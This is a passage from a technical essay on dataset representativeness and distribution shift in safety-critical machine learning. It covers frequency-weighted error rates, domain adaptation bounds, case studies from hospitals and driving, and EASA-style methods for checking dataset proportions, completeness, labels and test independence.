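Khlaaf also objects to applying hardware failure rates to software, because software fails through design faults and not at random. Khlaaf considers several hardware methods unsuitable for AI, including fault trees. Pai uses a fault tree, arguing that chance enters through the inputs. This argument works while the frequencies of different inputs stay stable, as they may for an aircraft that meets the same kind of sign on every flight. It is weak for a public chatbot, whose users bring new tasks from month to month,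 so a failure probability measured on last year's questions may not apply to this year's. A provider can restore some of that stability by offering a separate product for each use, with its own ODD and tolerated error rate.

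## How representative data reduces errors in operation

Once developers have stated the operating conditions, they need data in which those conditions occur. A dataset is representative if each condition makes up the same share of it as it does of operation. Representative test data makes the measured error rate match the one users will experience, but it does not change the model. Representative training data can improve the model.

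### Error rates weighted by frequency

Pai's sum in the first section ran over individual inputs, which nobody can list. Grouping the inputs into conditions gives a version that a developer can calculate:

Error rate in operation = sum over all conditions of (frequency of the condition) × (error rate in that condition)

Suppose a model that recognises road signs is wrong on 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images. On a dataset with 90% daytime images, its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. For a haulage company that does half its driving at night, the same model's error rate would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. If the developer adds night images to the training data and the night error falls to 8%, the company's error rate drops to 5%.

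| Training data | Day error | Night error | Overall, 90% day | Overall, 50% day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% |
| With added night images | 2% | 8% | 2.6% | 5% |

The improvement at night lowers the haulage company's error rate by 6 percentage points, but the rate on the dataset that is 90% daytime by only 1.2 points. Removing every daytime mistake would have lowered the company's rate only from 11% to 10%. A developer who looks only at the mostly daytime dataset will underestimate both the problem and the benefit of solving it.

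Night images may be harder, but training also favours daytime images when they are the majority. The fitting algorithm lowers the average error over all training examples. If 90% of them are daytime images, a parameter change that corrects the model's output on 1% of the daytime images and makes it wrong on 5% of the night images lowers the average error by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points, so the algorithm will tend to keep it. With equal numbers of day and night images, the same change would raise the average error by 2 points. This trade-off is less important for a large network, which may have enough parameters to fit both groups. However, the network will still have few night images to learn from, so its predictions on them will have high variance.

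MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) advises evaluators at the US Department of Defense to build test sets that reflect the range of conditions and how likely each is. Since the likelihoods are often uncertain, it also suggests measuring performance on separate parts of the test set. The haulage company could then put its own frequencies into the formula. This works only if the conditions are defined narrowly enough, because an error rate measured on lit city streets may not hold on dark country roads, though both count as night.

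### What can change between development and operation

Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the development data and the data encountered in operation. The remedy depends on what has changed.

For the haulage company, night images became more common, but the correct answer for any given image stayed the same. Better sampling corrects this mismatch. If the developer already has some night images, giving each of them more weight in training has a similar effect. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guaranteed limit on how much worse the reweighted model can be than the best model for the new setting, provided the relation between input and answer is the same in the old and new settings. The limit depends on the number of examples and on how different the settings are. Reweighting does not help with a condition that is missing from the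 data.

How often each outcome occurs can also change between training and operation. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied intensive care records from 12 American hospitals and found that 1.9% of patients died at one of them, against 5 to 10% at others. Suppose that, at a hospital where 10% of patients die, a certain pattern of readings means a 40% risk of death, or odds of 0.67 (0.4/0.6). At a hospital where 2% die, the overall odds of death are 5.4 times lower. If the pattern is as common as before among patients who die and among those who survive, the odds for patients with the pattern fall to 0.12, which is a risk of 11%. A model trained on the first hospital's records would overstate their risk almost fourfold. Training on records from the second hospital would fix this, but a developer who knows the new death rate can also correct the outputs with the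 same arithmetic.

Sampling the old setting more representatively does not help when the relation between input and answer changes. If a laboratory introduces a more sensitive blood test, a reading of 50 may no longer mean what it used to, and a model trained on the old records will learn the old meaning, whatever proportions the developer mixes them in. The developer needs new records labeled with their answers, and may have to discard some of the old ones.

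It is hard to guess which events will matter. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the researchers detected no shift. They did detect shifts at another hospital when it changed how many tests it ran for two other blood markers. For patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUC then fell by 0.12. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random one who survives. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.)

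### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that connects a model's error in the setting it came from, the source, with its error in the setting where people will use it, the target. For any yes-or-no classifier h of a chosen type,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the error rate in the source and ε_T(h) the error rate in the target. The distance d(S, T) measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. Two models of the chosen type may disagree at one rate in the source and at another in the target, and half of d is the largest gap between these rates for any such pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single model of this type can achieve.

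To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement in the target exceeds their disagreement in the source by at most ½ d. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

If the source error is 3%, half the distance is 10 percentage points and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 17%. It may well be far lower, so the bound is more useful for showing what contributes to the error than for predicting it.

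A developer can estimate d without correct answers by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it separates them, the greater the distance. With finite samples, the full theorem adds a margin for sampling error. Estimating λ, which reflects changes in the relation between input and answer, requires labelled examples from the target. If the same reading means "ill" in one hospital and "healthy" in another, no single model is right in both, even if the two sets of readings look identical. The researchers expect λ to be small in practice, which is reasonable for road signs but needs checking wherever people define or measure the answer differently.

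The theory also covers the common case of a large old dataset and a few new examples. The developer can minimise a weighted average of the two errors, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source. For any model, this average differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α) × (½ d + λ). With the figures above, that is at most 7 points for α = 0.5 and 1.4 points for α = 0.9. But a high α makes the result depend on the few target examples, which raises the variance, so the best weight depends on the distance and on both sample sizes. In a text sentiment classification experiment, Ben-David and colleagues found intermediate weights that did better than using only source data, only target data, or the same weight for every example.

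### Uncertainty that more of the same data never reduces

In the night example, daytime images are still of some use, since a sign has the same shape in the dark. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young constructs a case in which data from one region, day, are useless in another, night. Every training example comes from the day, where each answer is a separate toss of a fair coin. The answer to every night case is the result of a single hidden coin toss, which has no connection with the daytime answers.

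After a million daytime examples, the developer's uncertainty about the night is still one bit, the same as at the start. A single night example then reduces it to zero.

This uncertainty is not aleatoric, because anyone who knew the hidden coin would be certain of the answer, but more daytime data do not reduce it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty in two, which makes three kinds in all:

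| Kind | What reduces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | No data | The next daytime coin toss |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same distribution | The unknown bias of a coin that the developer can keep tossing |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Only data gathered in a different way | The hidden coin |

The kinds of uncertainty in the middle and last rows require different purchases. If a team finds high uncertainty on night images and it is of the last kind, ordering another 100,000 images from the same daytime fleet will waste money. The team may not notice, because comparing the outputs of several trained models, a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, does not reliably reveal this kind of uncertainty.

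The result also holds when the night answers are noisy. If each answer has a 10% chance of differing from the hidden coin, a single night example no longer reveals the coin's value with certainty. But an upper bound on the uncertainty that night data can remove falls by 40% with each further night example, while daytime examples still remove none of it.

### Experiments that added data from the target setting

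To find out whether data from the target setting help, researchers train one model with them and another without, then test both on the same target data. Testing a single model in two settings is less informative, because the target cases may just be harder. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, uses the two-model comparison for most of its tasks where this is feasible. According to the paper, the comparison can understate how much performance is lost without target data, because a model that has to fit both settings may do worse than one trained on the target alone.

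In an early medical example, the 2022 Diverse Dermatology Images study, Daneshjou and colleagues found that skin disease classifiers did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and that fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller dataset) reduced the gap, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*. The problem has persisted since that study, and the meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports an average AUC loss of 0.07 on darker skin.

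The Toronto study is larger, with 143,049 patients. Subasri and colleagues trained separate models on the five academic hospitals, on the two community hospitals and on all seven. Training on all seven raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 for both types of hospital. For the community hospitals, the standard deviation of the gain was also 0.04, so their improvement is less certain than the average suggests.

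*GreenRFM* (2026) tested increasing amounts of adaptation on a radiology model at a new hospital. Retraining only the final step, which turns image features into diagnoses, gave an AUC of 0.768, 5.4 points more than an adjustment for differences in scanners and imaging protocols. Training a new model on the hospital's own data gave 0.804, and fine-tuning the whole existing model gave 0.821. The researchers infer that local disease frequencies, diagnostic thresholds and the meaning of the labels mattered more than the scanners. If so, collecting images from the same brand of scanner elsewhere would have left most of the problem unsolved.

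Local data also reduce the need for data from elsewhere. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), models trained at one institution generally became competitive with multi-site models after several thousand local examples. Local data can also improve language models. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* reports that fine-tuning on clinical notes from South Asia consistently improved results in the same clinical context.

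The gains are often uneven. *PhaseShift* (2026) forecasts how traffic will move through junctions with signals. Fine-tuning on 1,000 short recordings from each new junction lowered the average error of forecasts 10 seconds ahead at three of five junctions. At the fourth the error hardly changed, and at the fifth it rose by 28%. At all five, the fine-tuned model still had a lower average error than a model trained from scratch on 100,000 local recordings. However, the fine-tuned models had also learned from about 400,000 recordings of other junctions, and the researchers did not train a model on the 1,000 recordings alone. The experiment therefore supports the whole procedure but does not show how much either dataset contributed.

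A model trained on local data can perform better overall but miss more of the cases that matter most. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* compares a model brought in from another hospital with models trained at the site. The local models found a larger share of the lesions in three classes but a smaller share in two, and the researchers consider both losses clinically important.

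A lower error on recorded data may not mean a better system. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers adapted a driving model to their own vehicle with 2,667 samples from three local trips. On a fourth trip, along streets not covered by the others, the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths fell from 1.12 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88 metres. Their procedure also required a check on the moving vehicle, after which they withheld the fine-tuned model. A recording cannot replace this check because, on the road, every steering decision changes the camera's next view.

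### When added data makes a model worse

Adding data from a second hospital can cause a model to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, showed this with four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on images from two hospitals, then tested each on held-out images from the two hospitals. They grouped patients by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and recorded the accuracy in the worst of the four groups. The added data lowered this accuracy in 43% of the 108 settings, even though it made the training data more similar to the test data. When they kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

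The cause is the difference in how often images are labelled as pneumonia, which is 6.8% in one hospital's collection and 1.3% in the other's. X-rays contain traces of the hospital's equipment and procedures, so a model trained on both collections can learn that images with the first hospital's traces are about five times as likely to show pneumonia. This shortcut makes the model more accurate for ill patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, but less accurate for the other two groups. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy changed in this pattern.

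The average error over both hospitals may even fall, because the hospital is a useful clue to the answer as long as the disease frequencies stay the same, but errors rise for ill patients at the hospital with little pneumonia. Balancing the disease frequencies by leaving out some images often helped but sometimes made the results worse. Extra data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia. The pneumonia models were poor, with a median accuracy of 16% in their worst group, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the damage in a usable product.

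Shen and colleagues found that the effect of adding data depends on its source. At one hospital, a simple model trained on the hospital's own records predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and a mixture of records from all hospitals left it unchanged. The researchers measured similarity by training a classifier to tell the hospitals' records apart, much as one estimates d in the bound. The resulting score correlated only weakly (−0.30) with the change in performance between hospitals. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals also reduced accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 75% to 50%, though the researchers suspect that small numbers explain this.

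Data from one source can also reduce errors on another without the reverse being true. In Toronto, models from the academic hospitals worked at the community hospitals, but models from the community hospitals did not work at the academic ones. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) describes the same asymmetry between types of task used to train language models. A distance such as d is the same in both directions, so developers cannot use it to predict which of two datasets will benefit from the other. They have to train with and without the extra source and compare the errors on target data.

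### Why training data may need different proportions from operation

Training data that exactly matches operating conditions can contain very few examples of rare, dangerous ones. Suppose dense fog appears in 1 of every 1,000 images. A representative training set of 10,000 images then contains about ten fog images. If the model is wrong on half of all fog images, those mistakes add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, so they have little effect on training and are easy for the developer to overlook in a summary figure. To account for harm, the developer has to multiply each condition's term in the frequency-weighted formula by the damage a mistake in that condition would do.

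In Young's construction, proportional sampling reduces uncertainty slowly when a condition is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 training examples now comes from the night, and each night answer again has a 10% chance of differing from the hidden coin. At least a quarter of the removable uncertainty remains until the developer has collected about 780 training examples. In general, the number needed is inversely proportional to the condition's frequency, so a condition ten times as rare takes ten times as much data. Going out at night to collect a dozen examples would take far less effort.

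Equal numbers of images from each group are not always enough. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* compared a skin cancer model for lighter skin with one for darker skin, using the same number of images for each. The model for darker skin still did worse. The researchers suggest that it needs more examples because the diseases vary more in appearance on darker skin. However, they had few images and call for a larger study.

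*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) proves that, in certain regression problems, examples from a shifted distribution can reduce error on the target distribution, the one the model meets in operation, more than the same number of target examples. This happens when the shifted data put more weight on fine detail that target examples seldom reveal. When the shift goes in the opposite direction, the developer needs far more shifted examples than target ones to benefit at all, so the theorem does not justify using whatever data are available.

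A developer can over-represent fog in the training data and weight the test results by the real frequencies. If the developer over-represents an answer, for example by training on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the model will overstate the risk of illness, and its outputs need the odds correction described earlier. Developers cannot over-represent conditions for which they have no data. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls for training data that are both representative and complete, but acknowledges that nobody can record situations that have not happened yet. It describes simulation and altered copies of existing data as common ways to fill the gaps, and adds that finding the gaps can be very hard.

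### The floor under the gains

No sampling scheme can bring a model's error rate below the irreducible error of the target setting. If half of the haulage company's images are taken at night, and these are so dark that the best possible model is wrong on 6% of them, the overall error rate cannot fall below 3%, even if the model makes no errors by day.

Inaccurate reference answers can limit the gains much earlier. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) adapted a hospital model to a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Without adaptation, the model's measurements differed from the hospital record by 17.1 mm on average. Fine-tuning on two images from the new probe made the result significantly worse. With more images, the error fell by about 0.75 mm per doubling, to 15.7 mm with sixteen images and 16.0 mm with twenty-seven, but the improvement over the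 original model was not statistically significant at any size. The head outlines used as correct answers in fine-tuning differed from the hospital record by 10.4 mm, so even a model that reproduced them perfectly would be about 10 mm from the record. Better outlines may therefore help more here than additional images.

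## Collecting a dataset and checking that it is representative

To check whether a dataset is representative, developers need to compare it with a statement of how often each condition occurs in operation. Producing that statement is usually harder than making the comparison, and a mistake in it can make a representative dataset look unrepresentative, or the reverse.

### Definitions of representative and complete

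Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, data are representative if their distribution matches the environment they are meant to capture and if they are "free of biases". *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety engineers use "environment" sometimes for the operational design domain (ODD) and sometimes for the target operational domain. The paper compares data with the overlap of the two.

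EASA's glossary defines a representative dataset by comparison with the actual inputs in the intended application. But EASA also expects the developer to specify a distribution for each parameter in the model-level ODD, and a developer may check the data against those distributions instead. If the specified distributions don't match the frequencies in operation, a dataset can pass this check and still give a misleading error rate.

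A dataset is complete if every relevant condition and combination of conditions occurs in it, in any proportion. EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals, which cuts the input space into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. A dataset can be complete without being representative, for example if it contains exactly 100 images of every condition. Conversely, a random sample of 1,000 images from operation is representative within the limits of chance, but it has a 90% chance of missing a condition that occurs once in 10,000 images.

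### Different proportions for training and testing

The previous section gave reasons for over-representing rare conditions in training data, but doing so in test data changes the test result. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from a Berlin company, imagines two testers of a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tests it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while the other reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Both could have reached 90.7% by weighting their results to match the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany.

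Test data must therefore either match the conditions in operation or have known weights that correct for the difference. These weights depend on how the developer collected the data. If a team keeps every fog image from its recordings but only one in ten of the others, each fog image should count a tenth as much as any other image. If the team instead downloads fog images from the internet, it must find out from another source how common fog is. Even correct weights do not help if the downloaded fog looks different from the fog on the route.

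EASA asks developers to consider completeness and representativeness for training, validation and test data, and Wiesbrock also wants training data to be representative. Taken literally, this would rule out over-sampling. A developer can still over-sample by writing down a separate target distribution for the training data and giving the reason for each difference from operating conditions. An assessor can then tell whether extra fog data, for example, was included deliberately or collected by accident.

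### Choosing a target and measuring the distance from it

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure developed at the German Aerospace Center. The developer first chooses a target distribution for each parameter in the operational design domain (ODD), preferably based on representative real data. If there are none, the developer uses, in order of preference, a representative simulation, an assumption based on physics, or expert judgement or an industry standard. If all of these fail, the developer marks the parameter as undefined and investigates further. In every case, the developer records the source and the reason.

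The developer then divides the parameter's range into intervals, called bins, and checks that each contains at least one data point. If any bin is empty, the parameter fails immediately, and the developer may not merge bins afterwards to remove the empty one. If all the bins are filled, the developer measures how far the data are from the target. If the distance is too large, each bin's contribution to it shows which values are too rare. The developer collects more data for those values and repeats the check.

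Let P(i) be the share of the target distribution in bin i, Q(i) the share of the dataset in that bin, and n the number of data points. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = sum over all bins of P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It grows quickly when the target has a substantial share in a bin that contains hardly any data. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues replace a share of 0 with one in a million.

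The chi-squared statistic is

χ² = n × sum over all bins of (Q(i) − P(i))² / P(i)

A chi-squared test rejects the dataset if chance alone would produce a statistic at least this large less than 5% of the time when sampling from the target distribution. For fixed proportions, χ² grows in proportion to the number of images, n, so a large dataset can fail because of a very small difference. Suppose the target is 50% night images and the dataset has 49.5%. Then χ² is 0.0001n. With 10,000 images, χ² is 1, well below the limit of 3.84 for two bins, and the dataset passes. With 1.97 million images, χ² is 197 and the dataset fails, although the proportions are the same and the difference would hardly affect any error rate.

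The test is unnecessary for large datasets, because no real dataset follows its target exactly and the test will detect the difference if there is enough data. With very little data, even a badly skewed dataset may pass. The test also assumes that data points are independent, but developers often record many points from one journey.

Cramér's V removes the effect of the sample size:

V = √(χ² / n)

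For the night images, V is 0.01 with either number of images. EASA mentions the chi-squared test as one possible method but sets no limits for the KL divergence or V, so Stefani and colleagues propose these:

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
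| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

### The collision-avoidance case

Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on 1.97 million rows of simulated two-aircraft encounters, which they had produced for earlier experiments with collision-avoidance models. They had no real operating data, so they set the targets using expert judgement and engineering assumptions. They used 100 bins for most parameters.

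| Parameter | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical advice* | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own climb or descent rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| *Horizontal advice* | | | | |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
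| Bearing of the other aircraft | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Speed of the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Counting filled bins is not enough, as the altitude data show. They fill almost 90% of the bins, but most lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in either direction. The chi-squared test did not help, because it rejected even the data on time to closest approach for vertical advice, which follow the target almost perfectly, at every number of bins the researchers tried.

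The KL divergence and Cramér's V disagree on three parameters. This should not affect the decision, because all three have empty bins and fail the procedure before the developer measures any distance. Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to those empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence, but this cannot be the whole explanation. An empty bin with 1% of the target adds 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001), or about 0.09, to the KL divergence. More than 99% of the bins for the bearing contain data, so empty bins can account for only about a tenth of its divergence of 1.12.

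Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the researchers calculated V. When two distributions are close, the KL divergence is about half the square of V. The night images fit this relationship, with a divergence of 0.00005 and a V of 0.01. For the distance between the aircraft, the divergence of 0.0236 implies a V of about 0.22, but the published value is 0.021, roughly ten times smaller. Dividing χ² by the number of bins minus one, as well as by n, would make V smaller by this factor. Stefani and colleagues mention such a division in their discussion, but it is not in their formula. Using the formula as written, V for the relative altitude would be about 1.67, which is a clear failure, and the two measures would agree.

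The limits in the table are also rules of thumb. Those for V come from conventions for effect sizes in the behavioural sciences, and Stefani and colleagues say that developers must tie the limits to each parameter's importance for safety before using them in a formal certification argument. The two scales can also give different ratings for the same dataset. Suppose half of a vehicle's operation is at night but only 35% of the test images show night scenes. The KL divergence is 0.047, which is excellent, while V is 0.30, which is poor. For the road-sign model in the previous section, with errors on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, this dataset would give an error rate of 8.3% instead of the 11% expected in operation. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on the permitted error rate, which neither scale takes into account.

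The assumed targets are a bigger problem than the limits. As Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, aircraft in realistic encounters tend to be at similar altitudes, so the altitude data may have failed partly because the target was too broad. Adding encounters at large altitude differences would then improve the score but make the dataset less realistic. The good results also depend on the targets. Recording at fixed intervals produces a uniform distribution of times to closest approach, and the researchers chose a uniform target for that reason, so the data could hardly fail to match it. They also set the other aircraft's climb rate to zero in the ODD because the simulations had never varied it, so comparing the dataset with that ODD could not reveal that it lacks encounters in which the other aircraft climbs.

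### What checking parameters one at a time misses

A dataset can match the target for every parameter and still lack an important combination. In this invented example, half of the operation takes place at night and 20% in rain, and the dataset has the same shares:

| Condition | Operation | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 40% | 30% |
| Rainy day | 10% | 20% |
| Dry night | 40% | 50% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 0% |

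The KL divergence and V are zero for time of day and weather separately, yet the dataset contains no rainy nights. A developer could find this gap by counting the examples in every combination, but that soon becomes impossible as parameters are added. Five parameters with 100 bins each have 10 billion combinations, far more than any dataset could fill.

Pairwise combination testing reduces the task to pairs. For any two parameters, every pair of values has to occur in at least one case, whatever the other parameters are. The five parameters have ten pairings of 10,000 value pairs each, which makes 100,000 pairs instead of 10 billion combinations. With only two values per parameter, there are 32 combinations and 40 pairs, and six cases are enough to cover all the pairs:

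| Weather | Road | Time | Traffic | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Motorway | Day | Light | Low |
| Bad | City | Day | Light | High |
| Bad | Motorway | Night | Heavy | Low |
| Bad | Motorway | Night | Light | High |
| Clear | City | Night | Heavy | Low |
| Clear | City | Day | Heavy | High |

Bad weather occurs with both kinds of road and at both times of day, but no case combines bad weather, a city road and night. If the model fails only when all three occur together, testing it on the six cases will not reveal the failure. The developer can instead require every combination of three conditions, but this takes more cases.

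Pairwise testing addresses completeness but does not give the cases realistic proportions. Half the cases in the table have bad weather, regardless of how often it occurs in operation. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial selection for this reason, and reports that in earlier experiments even a rough statistical model of the operating conditions gave significantly better test sets. The objection is sound when the purpose is to estimate an error rate, but combinatorial selection is still useful because a sample in realistic proportions may contain no example of a rare and dangerous combination.

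In the German procedure, the developer checks the proportions before the combinations, because data added to correct the proportions also change which combinations are present. Adding rainy nights to fill in a missing combination also changes the share of rain, so the developer has to check the proportions again afterwards or keep the added cases in a separate set that does not count towards the overall error rate.

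### Comparing joint categories with an uncertain target

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, compare whole combinations. They divide weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed into two values each, and treat each of the 32 combinations as a category. They then compute the total variation distance between the dataset and the target operational domain:

Distance = ½ × sum over all categories of |share in the dataset − share in operation|

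The distance lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the dataset and operation in the probability of any group of categories. For the dataset without rainy nights it is 0.2. Unlike the KL divergence or V, it has a simple relation to the error rate. If the model's error rate within each category is the same in the dataset as in operation, the overall error rates differ by at most the distance times the gap between the highest and lowest category error rates. In the example with too few night images, the distance is 0.15 and the gap is 18 percentage points, so the measured rate can be off by up to 2.7 points, which is the difference between 8.3% and 11%.

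The condition about equal error rates is hard to meet. Wiesbrock recommends dividing categories further until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each, but acknowledges that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources.

The shares in operation are themselves uncertain, because the developer can estimate them only from limited records. The Warwick researchers combine a prior belief about each category with the observed cases:

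Estimated share = (s × prior share + observed cases in the category) / (s + all observed cases)

The number s measures how strongly the developer trusts the prior belief, in imaginary observations. Since nobody can justify an exact value, the researchers use a range, such as 5 to 20, and obtain an interval of estimates. Suppose experts expect 5% of trips to take place on rainy city nights, but the company has records of 20 trips, of which three did. The estimate is (0.25 + 3) / 25, or 13%, for s = 5 and (1 + 3) / 40, or 10%, for s = 20. If 300 of 2,000 trips had been of this kind, the interval would shrink to between 14.9% and 15.0%. The researchers use the interval to calculate the distance, which is then also an interval, and if it is wide, the developer should collect more records of operation.

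In their numerical example, the researchers generated 1,600 scenarios and deliberately over-sampled difficult conditions, which raised the share of bad weather from 30% to about 38%. They report a distance between 0.00114 and 0.00452 and conclude that the scenarios are highly representative. However, the figures rise with s exactly as they would if the researchers had used the same 1,600 scenarios as the observed operating data, which would guarantee a distance close to zero. Comparing the scenarios directly with the stated prior shares gives a distance of about 0.11, so the example shows how to calculate the distance but is not evidence that the scenarios are representative.

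The interval also leaves out the chance that the 20 trips were unusual, because it measures only how much the average estimate depends on s. With three cases in 20, the true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%, while the interval runs from 10% to 13%. A developer with few records should therefore also calculate the sampling error. Another weakness, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to address, is that the dataset and the estimate of operation often come from the same limited records and so have the same gaps.

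Specifying how the categories depend on one another takes considerable work. In the Warwick example, road type affects weather and speed, and time of day affects traffic. Wiesbrock's method makes this easier for larger models. The developer states how often each condition occurs and describes the dependencies as functions, and an algorithm computes the probabilities of the combinations.

### Images, sound and other data without simple parameters

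A table of weather and speed leaves out most of what is in a photograph. EASA notes that nobody can list all possible backgrounds. Developers can compare the dataset with new operational images on simple properties such as brightness, or train a classifier to tell the two apart, as in the estimate of d in the previous section. If the classifier succeeds, the dataset differs from the operational images in some way, but the developer still has to find out whether the difference affects the model's errors.

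In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA that ended in 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and tested the most promising on aviation data. None measured completeness or representativeness separately from other influences on data quality, and all required careful analysis by experts. The methods gave usable information about tables and images, but not helpful results for recorded speech. For such data, a developer can note the conditions of each recording, such as the speaker's accent and the background noise, and apply the distance measures to those, although this misses any difference nobody thought to note.

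### Checking the labels

Wrong labels make the measured error rate inaccurate, even when the dataset is representative. EASA expects developers to write down and review their labelling rules, and to verify the labels, taking particular care with those assigned by hand. A team that hires an outside company to label its data has to specify the quality of labelling the company must achieve.

To check the labels, a second person can label a random sample without seeing the first labels, and an expert can settle any disagreements. If the expert finds ten wrong labels in 500, about 2% of all labels are probably wrong, and the test cannot demonstrate an error rate of 1%. This check will miss mistakes that both people made, such as overlooking a sign in the dark.

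Rechecking only the labels that disagree with the model's outputs saves time, but it can make the measured error rate too low. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 yes-or-no test labels are wrong, and that the model gives the correct answer in 20 of these cases and the same wrong answer as the label in the other ten. The developer will find and correct the 20 labels that were wrongly counted against the model, but miss the ten that hide real errors. The measured error rate will then be one percentage point too low.

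Other mistakes can enter when developers clean the data. EASA mentions temperatures in Fahrenheit among values in Celsius, which are hard to find if they fall inside the permitted range. A reading of 40 °F entered as 40 °C records a cold day as a hot one and puts it in the wrong bin. Removing supposed outliers can delete conditions that the dataset needs. Replacing missing values with the average, which EASA lists as a common option, makes a parameter look less varied than it is. Developers should therefore compare the data with the target again after cleaning, and record every change so that others can repeat it.

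### Keeping the test data independent

EASA requires that the test data for safety-related applications share no data points with the training or validation data. This is necessary but not nearly enough. The sign detector's camera takes ten images a second, so at 30 knots successive images are only 1.5 metres apart. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing, then for 96% of the test images, the image taken just before or just after will be in the training data. A model that has memorised the training images will therefore do well in the test, even though the two sets share no images.

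EASA's glossary also requires a certain level of statistical independence, which the developer can achieve by keeping related data in the same set, such as all images of one approach or all records of one patient. How to group the data depends on the intended use. If an airline will use the detector at new airports, the test set should contain only airports that are absent from the training data, because different approaches at the same airport share its signs and surroundings.

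A test set can also lose its independence after it is used. EASA warns that a developer who changes the training data in response to test errors may need a new test set. Collecting several test sets at the start is cheaper than collecting more data under the same conditions later.

### Simulated data

EASA prefers real data for testing but accepts simulated data as a supplement, for example to cover situations at the limits of what an aircraft can do. It makes an exception for models that imitate a detailed physical simulation, which may be tested entirely on data from that simulation.

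Simulated data easily pass the checks in this section because a developer can make a simulator produce any distribution. Generating 1,000 snow images fills the snow bin and brings the distance to zero, even if the images look nothing like camera images of real snow. The distance measures compare only the recorded parameters, so developers have to test separately whether the simulation is faithful.

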